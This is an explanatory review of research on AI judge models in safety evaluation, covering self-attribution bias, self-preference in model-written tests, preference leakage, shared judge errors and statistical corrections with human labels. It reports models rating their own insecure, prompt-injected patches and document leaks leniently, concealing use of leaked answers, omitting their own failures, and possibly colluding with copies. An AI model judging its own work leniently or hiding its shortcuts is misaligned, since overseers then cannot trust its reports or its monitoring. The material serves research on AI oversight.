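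The other main tasks concerned models that operate a computer. One set had 200 ready-made situations. Half involved phishing or scam emails, and the rest included fake technical support, malware pop-ups and genuine system notices. In another, the model was in charge of a company's email, faced a threat of being replaced, and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

### Kinder marks for bad work

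Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a judge separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that the judge scored a randomly chosen patch that passed its tests higher than a randomly chosen patch that failed, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, its AUROC was 0.99, meaning it ranked about one pair in a hundred in the wrong order. Its AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as its own earlier message, and to 0.89, or about eleven wrong pairs in a hundred, when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply.

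Uniform leniency wouldn't lower the AUROC. If GPT-5 had added one point to every patch's score, the ranking would have stayed the same, and a developer could have compensated by raising the pass mark by one point. But GPT-5 raised the scores of its failed patches more than those of its working ones, so no single adjustment to the pass mark would restore the lost accuracy. The uneven increase may be partly due to the scale, since a patch that already has nine out of ten can gain only one more point.

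In the study's most quoted result, from one setting, a judge was five times more likely to approve an insecure patch that had followed a prompt injection when the conversation presented the patch as the judge's own. None of these patches should have been approved. A fivefold increase could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, so the ratio matters less than the direction.

A few individual scores changed completely. In the email test, a Claude Opus model sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at nine or ten in a fresh context, but at zero when the leak was its own earlier action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

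Every model showed the bias on at least one task, though not on every task. The computer-use results may be somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded cases in which a model denied having taken the harmful action or chose a safer one instead. The models in those cases were presumably among the least inclined to excuse the harmful action.

### Stating authorship and implying it

Khullar and colleagues tested whether a model goes easy on the insecure patches because it believes it wrote them. In a fresh context, they told the judge either that it had written the patch or that another model had, or they didn't mention the author. Each model's average risk ratings were usually within half a point of each other across these three conditions. The ratings fell much further when the patch appeared in the model's own turn, which suggests that belief about authorship is not the main cause of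 the leniency.

The bias also depends on whether the model actually wrote the patch. Khullar and colleagues prefilled the assistant's turn with other models' patches. Across many pairs of author and judge, the bias was strongest when a model judged its own patches, and it was much weaker and often disappeared with other models' patches. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, kept an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when the conversation presented them as its own.

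This comparison helps rule out the possibility that the model simply treats the follow-up question as a request for a gentler review. If it did, the marks should have risen no matter who wrote the patch. The model must somehow be responding to its own work as well as to where that work appears in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Tsui and colleagues in which models corrected errors from outside sources but missed identical ones in their own output.

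Nobody has yet shown what happens inside the model to produce this bias. Khullar and colleagues compare it to people's habit of putting more money into a failing project because they started it, and suggest that developers may encourage the bias by training models to behave like consistent agents. Both ideas fit the results, but the experiments didn't test either.

The pattern has exceptions. Some models underestimated the risk in the 200 computer situations when the action appeared to be theirs, even though all the situations were ready-made. For ready-made essays on ethical questions, Khullar and colleagues write that shifts in the model's favour were more common, but in their ranking, seven of the ten models judged an essay more harshly, on average, when it appeared to be their own. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated such essays 0.74 points more leniently, and Google's Gemma 3 rated them 2.42 points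 more harshly. So there is good evidence that models are lenient towards code they have just written, but the evidence is mixed for material that someone else supplied.

### More reasoning made no consistent difference

Many models can write out private reasoning before they answer, and a developer can let them write more of it. Khullar and colleagues varied how much reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could write when judging the insecure patches, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. They tested only one model on one task, but the result agrees with the mixed results for reasoning in studies of self-preference.

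The bias weakened in some cases when the model reasoned for longer, but Khullar and colleagues doubt that the extra reasoning made the model fairer. The software usually deletes a model's private reasoning before the next turn, so the model later sees its patch without the reasoning that led to it. The patch may then look less like something the model would have written, and the model may treat it more like someone else's work.

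### Why saved examples make a judge look better

Developers normally check a judge model on a saved set of transcripts with known answers, so they can reuse the same test for every new judge. But the transcripts come from other models or from people, and self-attribution bias is weakest in those cases.

Suppose a judge scores bad patches in the collection at three or four out of ten and good ones at eight or nine. The developer sets the pass mark at six and has the judge review its own patches as it writes them. If the judge now gives its bad patches a six or seven, they pass, and the original test would have given the developer no warning. These scores are invented, but Khullar and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's code almost perfectly in the format in which GPT-5 misjudged its own.

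This objection applies to one of Anthropic's honesty tests. For the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave models the record of a coding session that had partly failed, with the work in the model's own turns, and asked for a summary. The failures included failing tests and missing features. Opus 4.8 left out the important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and more capable model. Anthropic acknowledged that the model being tested hadn't produced these sessions and that they were shorter than many real ones. It still considered the improvement genuine, which is plausible because the same limitations applied to every model. But 3.7% may underestimate how often Opus 4.8 would leave out problems in its own work.

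In a later test of models' own work, Anthropic gave them coding tasks with the solution somewhere in the files and checked whether they admitted to having used it. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1% of the time. Opus 4.8 did so less often, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Hiding a failed test is worse than not crediting a source, so the two tests can't show how much of the gap comes from the model having done the work itself. They do show that a model can be good at reporting faults in a supplied session and still fail to disclose its own shortcuts.

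### What happens when Anthropic tells Claude that Claude wrote it

Anthropic has run its own tests for favouritism because it uses Claude models to grade its audits. In its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, it described the danger that Claude might "intentionally or accidentally" collude with a target it recognised as itself or a closely related model.

In these tests, a judge scored the same transcript under Claude's name and under a competitor's. The misconduct in the transcripts included an agent misleading the user and giving itself extra permissions. A small model in the same class as Claude Haiku actually wrote all the transcripts, so that no judge could recognise its own writing. Anthropic ran four versions of the test, varying whether it reminded the judge that it was Claude and whether it let the judge reason before scoring.

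| Judge model | Extra leniency when told that Claude wrote the transcript |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| An earlier version of Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1 points, not statistically significant |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 points, in one of the four versions |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None measurable |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 points |

Smaller models did worse in the April card. Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured transcripts that it believed were Claude's, especially after a reminder that it was Claude, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured them in three of the four versions. Newer models haven't improved steadily. Opus 4.7 was more biased than Opus 4.6, and Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. This implies that Mythos 5, which graded the audit of Mythos 5.1, had not shown one. A developer that starts using its newest model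 as a judge therefore needs to run the test again.

An average difference of a tenth of a point is small. It would largely cancel out in a comparison between two Claude models, since it would apply to both, but not in a comparison with a competitor's model. The average could also hide large changes to a few scores. A judge would show the same 0.1 difference whether it added a tenth of a point to every transcript or five points to one in fifty, but a five-point increase could turn a serious failure into a pass. Khullar and colleagues' email test suggests that rare, large changes do occur, so it would help to know how many verdicts the label reversed.

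Anthropic's results are closer to those of Khullar and colleagues than they appear from the numbers. Anthropic's test states who wrote a transcript that the judge didn't write, and presents it in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues also found very little effect when they only stated the author's name in a fresh context. Anthropic has therefore shown that the label has little effect on its recent models, but not that these models would judge their own actions fairly in the same session, where GPT-5 did worst.

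The label test matches how Anthropic uses its judge, which reads finished transcripts in a separate session. It is much less informative about other uses. For example, when Opus 4.6 debugged the software that was testing it, an engineer in a hurry could have asked it in the same session whether the repair was correct. That would have been the easiest way to check the repair and, based on Khullar and colleagues' evidence, the one most likely to produce a lenient judgment.

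### A fresh context as a remedy

A fresh context works very well against self-attribution bias. Moving the same patches into the user's message raised GPT-5's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.99. Khullar and colleagues describe the failures they found as relatively easy to avoid in this way. The main drawback is extra computation, because a new session has to process the whole transcript again, while a follow-up question can reuse the processing already done.

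Starting a new session isn't enough by itself. For the later-turn version, the researchers saved each patch and put it back into the assistant's side of a conversation before asking for a rating. The bias returned, even though the model had no other memory of writing the patch. A developer who reloads the furniture session in its original format and adds a question at the end would recreate this condition. The transcript should instead go into the user's message as a document for review.

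A fresh context can also remove information that the judge needs. To decide whether the payment broke the rule, the judge has to see the rule and every message from the manager. But if the developer pastes in the full session, the judge also sees the merchant's threats and the target's excuses. Khullar and colleagues used single patches and short scenarios, and they caution that their results may not carry over to long, multi-turn sessions. Their experiments don't establish whether forty pages of a model's own reasoning would sway the judge even when placed in a user's message.

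A new session lets a model use knowledge it already has, but doesn't give it new abilities. GPT-5's AUROC of 0.99 means that it could easily tell its failed patches from its working ones once it saw them in a new session. A new session can't help a model that lacks the knowledge, as Chen and colleagues' judges may have when they preferred their own wrong answers in maths.

The same limit applies when the judge is a different model from the target's family. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, objects that most of the evaluators behind Anthropic's alignment findings came from the target's model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic's label test can't rule this out, because a judge that shares the target's mistake will excuse it under either label.

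A preference for familiar writing would also persist in a new session. Khullar and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues that traced self-preference to predictability. Models gave higher marks to text they found easy to predict. A model finds its own prose easy to predict in any session, because how predictable text is to a model depends on its weights.

A model that wanted to protect its copies could recognise its own work in a fresh context and deliberately pass it. Khullar and colleagues found leniency in models that they think were very unlikely to be scheming. They conclude that a model without hidden aims may still judge itself unfairly, and that leniency toward itself is weak evidence that a model has such aims. If the leniency disappears in a fresh context, a developer has good reason to blame the conversation's format. Leniency that remains could come from intent, familiar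 style or a shared mistake.

Separating these causes would take an experiment that neither group has run. Several models would each commit the same kinds of misconduct. Each model would then grade all the transcripts, unlabeled and in a fresh context, and its grades would be compared with verdicts that people had already agreed on. If a model passed its own failures more often than other models' failures that were equally hard to detect, a fresh context would not be enough, and the developer would need a different judge.

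## Experiments on models that write tests for themselves and their relatives

A model that writes its own test can raise its score before grading begins, because the judge can only mark the sessions it receives. Suppose the target model in the furniture test writes its own scenarios. It may choose situations it handles well, such as crude threats from the merchant, and phrase the emails in a style it follows easily. It may write a wrong answer into the marking guide, for example that a manager's silence counts as consent. It may also leave out failures it can't recognise. If the model takes "your manager told me it was fine" for approval, it is unlikely to write a scenario that tests whether an agent falls for that claim.

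Researchers have measured the effects of topic, style and wrong answers, mostly with maths, language and translation questions. The effect of missing scenarios is harder to measure because nothing in the results shows that they are missing.

### Higher scores on a model's own questions

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests of maths and language understanding, then gave every test to all seven. Some tests were harder than others, so the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models on the same test. They then took each model's ratio on its own test and subtracted its ratio on an established test written by people. A positive result means the model did better, relative to the others, on its own test than on the human one.

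The average advantage was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group averages 60% on a maths test, an advantage of 0.103 adds about six percentage points to the score of the model that wrote the test. The true advantage may be higher for some models, which had apparently been trained on the human-written questions, which inflated their baseline scores.

To find the cause, the researchers changed one factor at a time. They measured the effect of style by having each model reword the human questions while keeping the human answers. For topic, they took the model's questions and had OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for a person, reword and answer them. For wrong answers, they kept the human questions and used the model's own answers as the answer key.

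| Source of the advantage | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Topic | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong answers in the key matter most because a model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and is then marked correct. In a safety test, the description of what counts as a violation serves as the key. If the target model wrote "silence is consent" into that description, it would pass every session in which it followed that rule, even with an impartial judge.

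Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to have several models write the tests. The models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and compare their answers before settling the answer key. The researchers then combine the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined result. Across all their experiments, the method reduced the average advantage from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between the models' scores and their scores on human-written tests rose from 0.66 to 0.83.

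Most of the improvement came from combining the tests. In one maths experiment, repairing individual questions lowered the advantage only from 0.121 to 0.100, while combining the tests lowered it to 0.022 and the weighting lowered it to 0.014. The drop from combining the tests is partly arithmetic, since a model that writes a fifth of the questions can benefit from only a fifth of them. Combining tests can't correct a mistake that all the models writing them make, and the weighting could penalise an unusually revealing test because its results differ from the rest.

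### When the author is also the judge

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when one model both writes and grades a test. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write passages in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with relatively little training text. All three models translated every passage into English, and the researchers ranked the translations from first to third.

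When a separate scoring program graded the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own passages than on the other models' passages. When the model that wrote the passages also graded the translations, this advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model came first on its own test. A developer that replaces the judge but keeps scenarios written by the model being tested therefore removes only part of the advantage.

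The study also found evidence that models avoid material they handle badly. When a model had to write a passage together with its translation, it wrote passages it could translate better than those it wrote without a translation. Gemini's error score on Bemba fell from 8.5 to 2.7, though Claude's barely changed.

Xu and colleagues report that the bias was near zero when the models wrote and graded general chat requests in English or Korean, which is true of Gemini and Claude but not of GPT-4.1, whose advantage was about 0.2 places in English, Korean and Bemba. The researchers suggest that models write more varied text in languages they know well, which gives the model that wrote the test fewer habits to exploit. Safety tests in English may therefore be less biased than these translation tests were. A model might still write repetitively in English about an unfamiliar subject, but the study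 didn't test this.

Neither experiment can count the questions that no model wrote. A developer can look for such gaps by comparing the model's scenarios with a list from another source, such as real incidents or the handwritten scenarios that Anthropic uses. Suppose people list 40 ways to fake a manager's approval, and 500 model-written scenarios cover only 25 of them. Another 500 scenarios from the same model would probably cover the same 25, so the developer would do better to have people write tests for the other 15.

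### Judges related to the author of the training data

Many models learn partly from text that other models wrote. A judge may then favour a model that learned from the judge's own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this bias for the way the judge's preferences leak into the other model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 requests, then trained separate copies of two small models, one from Mistral and one from the Qwen family, on each set of answers. These "students" then competed in pairs, judged by the models whose answers they had learned from.

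Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60% of contests, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. The preference leakage score is the average of this excess for the two judges, so it would be 20% if Gemini favoured its own student equally.

With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the judge pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A score of zero doesn't prove that two judges are fair, because a pair would also score zero if both judges favoured the same student by the same amount.

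Li and colleagues defined three ways a judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data. The two can be the same model, can be linked by inheritance through training, or can belong to the same family. They tested each relationship using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students.

| Relation between the judge and the author of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
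| Inheritance: the author had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, a Mistral model was trained on GPT-4o's output and then generated the training data for a second Mistral model. GPT-4o favoured the second model about as strongly as it favoured models trained directly on its own output, even though GPT-4o and Mistral's models come from different companies. A developer that chose a judge only by company could avoid the weak connection between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but miss this much stronger one. Since developers seldom disclose all their training data, outsiders may have no way to check for such connections.

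The judges did not seem to recognise their students' answers. Given two answers, GPT-4o identified its own student's 52% of the time, close to chance. But a small program trained to identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82% of the time, so the students had picked up detectable habits. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic quirks reduced the score for one pair of judges from 17.5% to 9.0%. *Who Judges Matters* also links family favouritism to familiar text. The probability a judge assigned to an answer's wording accounted for about 61% of its preference for its own family.

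The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and larger on writing tasks and subjective qualities such as fairness. Judging whether an email to a manager was misleading is probably more like the second group. However, the student models were small and learned their answering style almost entirely from one teacher. When Li and colleagues mixed in other training data, the bias shrank roughly in proportion.

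Rewording does not reliably reduce bias. In a separate test with human verdicts, it did not reduce GPT-4's bias toward models trained on its answers. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a held-out set of examples worked best, reducing the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 on a scale where zero means its mistakes favour neither side.

### How two fair judges can miss the same failures

Impartial judges can still make the same mistakes as each other. Suppose a developer has 100 sessions in which the target broke the approval rule, and two judges each miss 20 of them. The developer investigates every session that either judge flags, so a violation goes undetected only if both judges miss it.

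Suppose two judges each miss 20 of 100 violations. If their mistakes are independent, the second judge catches, on average, all but four of the 20 that the first missed. If their mistakes are fully correlated, the second judge misses the same 20 and adds nothing. This can happen even if neither judge favours the target.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of failures that both judges miss:

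joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of violations that each judge misses, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. When each judge misses 20%, the formula reduces to 4% + 16% × ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, 12% of violations get past both judges, three times as many as would get past independent judges.

The formula also shows that the more independent judge isn't always the better choice. Suppose the first judge misses 20% of violations and the developer has two candidates for the second. A relative of the first judge also misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.36, so the pair misses 9.8%. A less closely related judge has a correlation of only 0.26 but misses 30%, so that pair misses 10.8%. The relative is the better choice here, provided that it doesn't also favour the target.

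### Measuring how similar models' mistakes are

Counting how often two models agree is a poor way to measure shared mistakes, because accurate models often agree by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is:

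CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, they exceed chance by 14.7 points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a CAPA of 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, rather than only its final choice.

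Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark answers by 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, as measured by CAPA, and the relationship remained after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

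The researchers also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, and harder questions explained little of this trend. The researchers couldn't establish why the trend occurs, and they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

A simpler measure is how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) calculated it from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed in 60% of these cases, compared with a third for random choices. Among 349 models on the other, they agreed in 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Some of this agreement may not indicate a shared flaw, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and accurate models will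 appear to make the same error wherever the official answer is wrong.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used some models' answers as the answer key for grading others. These judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They also underrated stronger models. The researchers recommend checking every combination of judge and tested model against known answers.

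### Is another developer's model independent enough?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

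"Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and some of the questions were ambiguous. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Newer models seem to have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, to choose the better of two answers. On general questions, each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. With that correlation, two judges would both miss about 13 of the 100 violations in the furniture example.

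On 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60. The three models averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. This is the most relevant result for safety testing, although choosing between two short answers is easier to study than grading a long session in which a model acts.

The evidence is mixed on whether models from different developers share fewer errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and Hossain and colleagues found almost none. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models assess true and false statements, reading their verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but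 the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when they read the same activity in another way. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made each model.

Models from competing companies may make the same mistakes because they share training text, are trained with similar methods, or are trained on one another's outputs. Nobody has separated these possible causes. Hossain and colleagues tried one common training method on three small models, and it slightly lowered the correlation between their errors, but the experiment was too small to rule out training methods in general as a cause.

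Using another developer's model is still a sensible precaution against favouritism. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, excludes any judge from the same company as the model under test, but the remaining judges may misread the evidence in the same way.

Adding weaker models to a panel can make its members' mistakes more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of leading models and small open-weight ones had a correlation of only 0.07. On the safety dataset, a panel of six leading and five small models was right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for the three leading models from different developers. The difference was ten answers and could be due to chance. On general questions, the three leading models did better than the mixed panel because the small models made many more mistakes.

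Adding human reviewers may make an evaluation more independent than adding another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Kohli estimated that a group of human annotators provided the equivalent of about twice as many independent votes as the models did. Neither study compared people with models on safety transcripts, where people also have blind spots.

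A developer can detect some shared mistakes without human grading. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." Two models that accept both statements must share an error, whichever statement is true. A developer could ask two judges, in separate sessions, whether the target followed the approval rule and whether it broke the rule. The check would miss judges that consistently treat silence as consent, because their answers wouldn't contradict each other.

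Planting known violations among the sessions would expose that mistake and let the developer count how many both judges miss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that misjudging how errors in the underlying research are related can make an overall safety assessment wrong, so the developer should report this count alongside each judge's error rate. People should write at least some of the planted violations. A model that doesn't recognise a kind of violation is unlikely to plant it, so two judges could score perfectly on a test that never included it.

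## Checking a judge model against human graders

A developer can still use a biased judge model if it knows how large the bias is. People grade a sample of the transcripts that the judge graded, and the developer compares the two sets of grades to estimate how often the judge is wrong. It can then correct the failure rate calculated from the judge's grades. This may be better than switching to another judge whose errors nobody has measured.

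### Correcting the failure rate

The comparison measures the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless transcripts it passes.

Suppose the target model breaks the approval rule in 100 of 2,000 furniture sessions, a true failure rate of 5%. The judge's sensitivity is 60%, so it flags 60 of the failures and misses 40. Its specificity is 99%, so it also flags 19 of the 1,900 harmless sessions. The total is 79 flags, or 3.95%, which makes the target look about a fifth safer than it is. The correction is:

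true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top line subtracts the 1% false alarm rate from 3.95%, leaving 2.95%. Dividing by 0.59 corrects for the failures that the judge missed and gives 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss cases and raise false alarms.

The formula is riskier for comparing two models. Suppose a rival model also fails in 100 of 2,000 sessions, but the judge is related to the target and catches more of the rival's failures, 80%. It flags 99 of the rival's sessions, or 4.95%, so the rival appears worse even though both models fail equally often. If the developer corrects both scores with the error rates it measured on the target, the target's rate becomes 5% and the rival's becomes 6.7%, which widens the false gap. The developer needs a separate human-graded sample for each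 model.

Fiedler (2026) observed this with real models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. A judge model from Mistral graded answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind.

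Measuring the error rates separately removed the false confidence but gave a 95% confidence interval (the range of plausible values) from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The interval was so wide because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09, where 1 is no better than guessing, so the formula divided by 0.09 and magnified small measurement errors.

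### Reading the transcripts that the judge passed

Human graders who read only the transcripts a judge flagged will not find the failures it missed. In the furniture example, they would confirm 60 of the 79 flags and lower the reported failure rate from 3.95% to 3%. The true rate is 5%, because another 40 failures are among the 1,921 sessions that the judge passed.

A random sample of 200 of those sessions would contain about four missed failures. Scaling that up gives an estimate of 38 missed failures in total, which is close to the real number. But four is a small count, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 11 missed failures to 97. The judge's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 38% to 85%.

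Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used a sample of this kind to check models that look for faults in AI tests, such as an answer left where the tested model could find it. They aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test. They then weighted the results so that, if people read 25 of 500 unflagged transcripts, each of the 25 counted as 20.

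They calculated that measuring sensitivity to within about 8.5 points requires about 100 confirmed faults. If one transcript in ten has a fault, people must read about 1,000 to find that many. At the 5% failure rate in the furniture example, they would have to read all 2,000. Even after choosing more flagged transcripts, Mohl and colleagues confirmed only 62 cases of the most common fault and 10 of the rarest. For the rarest, they estimated one model's sensitivity at 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

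Most of the uncertainty usually comes from the unflagged material. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes an audit of 508 database questions whose official answers might be wrong. People checked all 73 questions that an earlier review had flagged, but only 40 of the 305 that had raised no suspicion. The audit estimated that 17.5% of the official answers were defective, and those 305 questions accounted for three-quarters of the variance in that estimate.

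### How many human labels are enough?

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected score that allows for errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity. In one of its examples, about 200 human labels keep the interval under 10 percentage points wide. That example is easier than most, because the corrected score is zero and the method cuts off the half of the interval below zero. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

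A developer with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the failure rate people found. The table gives approximate margins of error for the furniture example if people label another 200 randomly chosen sessions.

| Use of the 200 human labels | 95% margin of error around the 5% rate |
|---|---|
| Report the people's failure rate and ignore the judge | ±3.0 points |
| Measure the judge's errors and apply the correction formula | ±3.7 points |
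| Combine the people's rate with the judge's scores | ±2.3 points |

The formula does worse than ignoring the judge because the 200 sessions would contain only about ten failures, too few to measure sensitivity well. Lee and colleagues calculate that, at a 5% failure rate, a judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 96% before the formula beats human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the formula to beat human labels alone, though one was accurate enough on an easier set of questions.

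The method in the last row is called prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists a growing number of studies that apply it to AI evaluation. The method starts from the failure rate that human graders found in their sample and uses the judge to adjust it. If the judge flags a larger share of sessions in the full set than in the human sample, the sample probably has too few failures by chance, so the method raises the estimate. In a refined version, a poor judge has little influence on the result.

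This method requires a random sample of the target's own transcripts. Lee and colleagues showed that its estimate becomes biased if the developer adds extra failures to the sample to measure sensitivity better. The correction formula still works in that case. In Fiedler's biology test, the refined version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

No method can make human labels unnecessary. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge no more capable than the target can at best halve the number of them needed. In the furniture example, the combined method makes 200 labels about as informative as 330 would be without a judge.

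Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each tested model, along with their uncertainty intervals and the number of human labels used to estimate them. If the judge is poor, the developer should make a weaker claim and avoid choosing a correction because it gives the most favorable result.

### Panels of judges

A developer that uses several judges has to decide how to combine their verdicts. Mohl and colleagues tried two rules for combining verdicts from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on leaked answers. Alone, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a sensitivity of 42%. Counting a flag from either model raised sensitivity to 75% but lowered specificity to 80%. Requiring a high average score raised specificity to 96% but lowered sensitivity to 39%. The first rule suits a search for dangerous behaviour if people have time to read the false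 alarms.

Majority voting can be worse than using the best judge alone, because the weaker judges outvote it. On one of Kohli's sets of questions, the majority vote of nine judges was right 78% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84%. Giving more accurate judges more weight barely helped, since the judges tended to make the same mistakes. But the developer needs human labels to find out which judge is best.

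A panel can also make a result look more certain than it is. Ten judges who each compare the same 100 pairs of answers cast 1,000 votes, but there are still only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether one side was significantly better. They found a significant difference in 79% of the sets when they counted every vote as independent evidence, and in 52% when they counted each pair once.

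Using more models finds more faults. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), models from three families missed 57 of 110 known defects across twenty readings. Models from six families missed 32 across forty readings, some of which had an extra sentence in the instructions. If a model has a 5% chance of noticing a defect in each reading, all twenty independent readings would miss it 36% of the time, so some of the 57 were probably just hard to notice.

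*DarkBench* (2025), which tests chatbots for manipulative behaviour, used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. To look for favouritism, it checked whether each judge scored models from its own family differently than the other two judges did.

### Judge models and human experts on safety tasks

Studies comparing judge models with people on safety tasks disagree about how good the judges are. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), judges agreed with human raters about which of two answers was safer only 62% to 71% of the time. Agreement was below 60% for every judge on self-harm and reached 78% for the best judge on child sexual abuse material. A jury of the larger models did well in every category.

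*Chain of Risk* (2026) is more favourable to judge models. Two judge models and three people scored the safety of 80 examples, and the judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. For final answers, the correlation was 0.82 between judges and people and 0.78 among people. Eighty examples are too few to show how a judge handles unusual failures.

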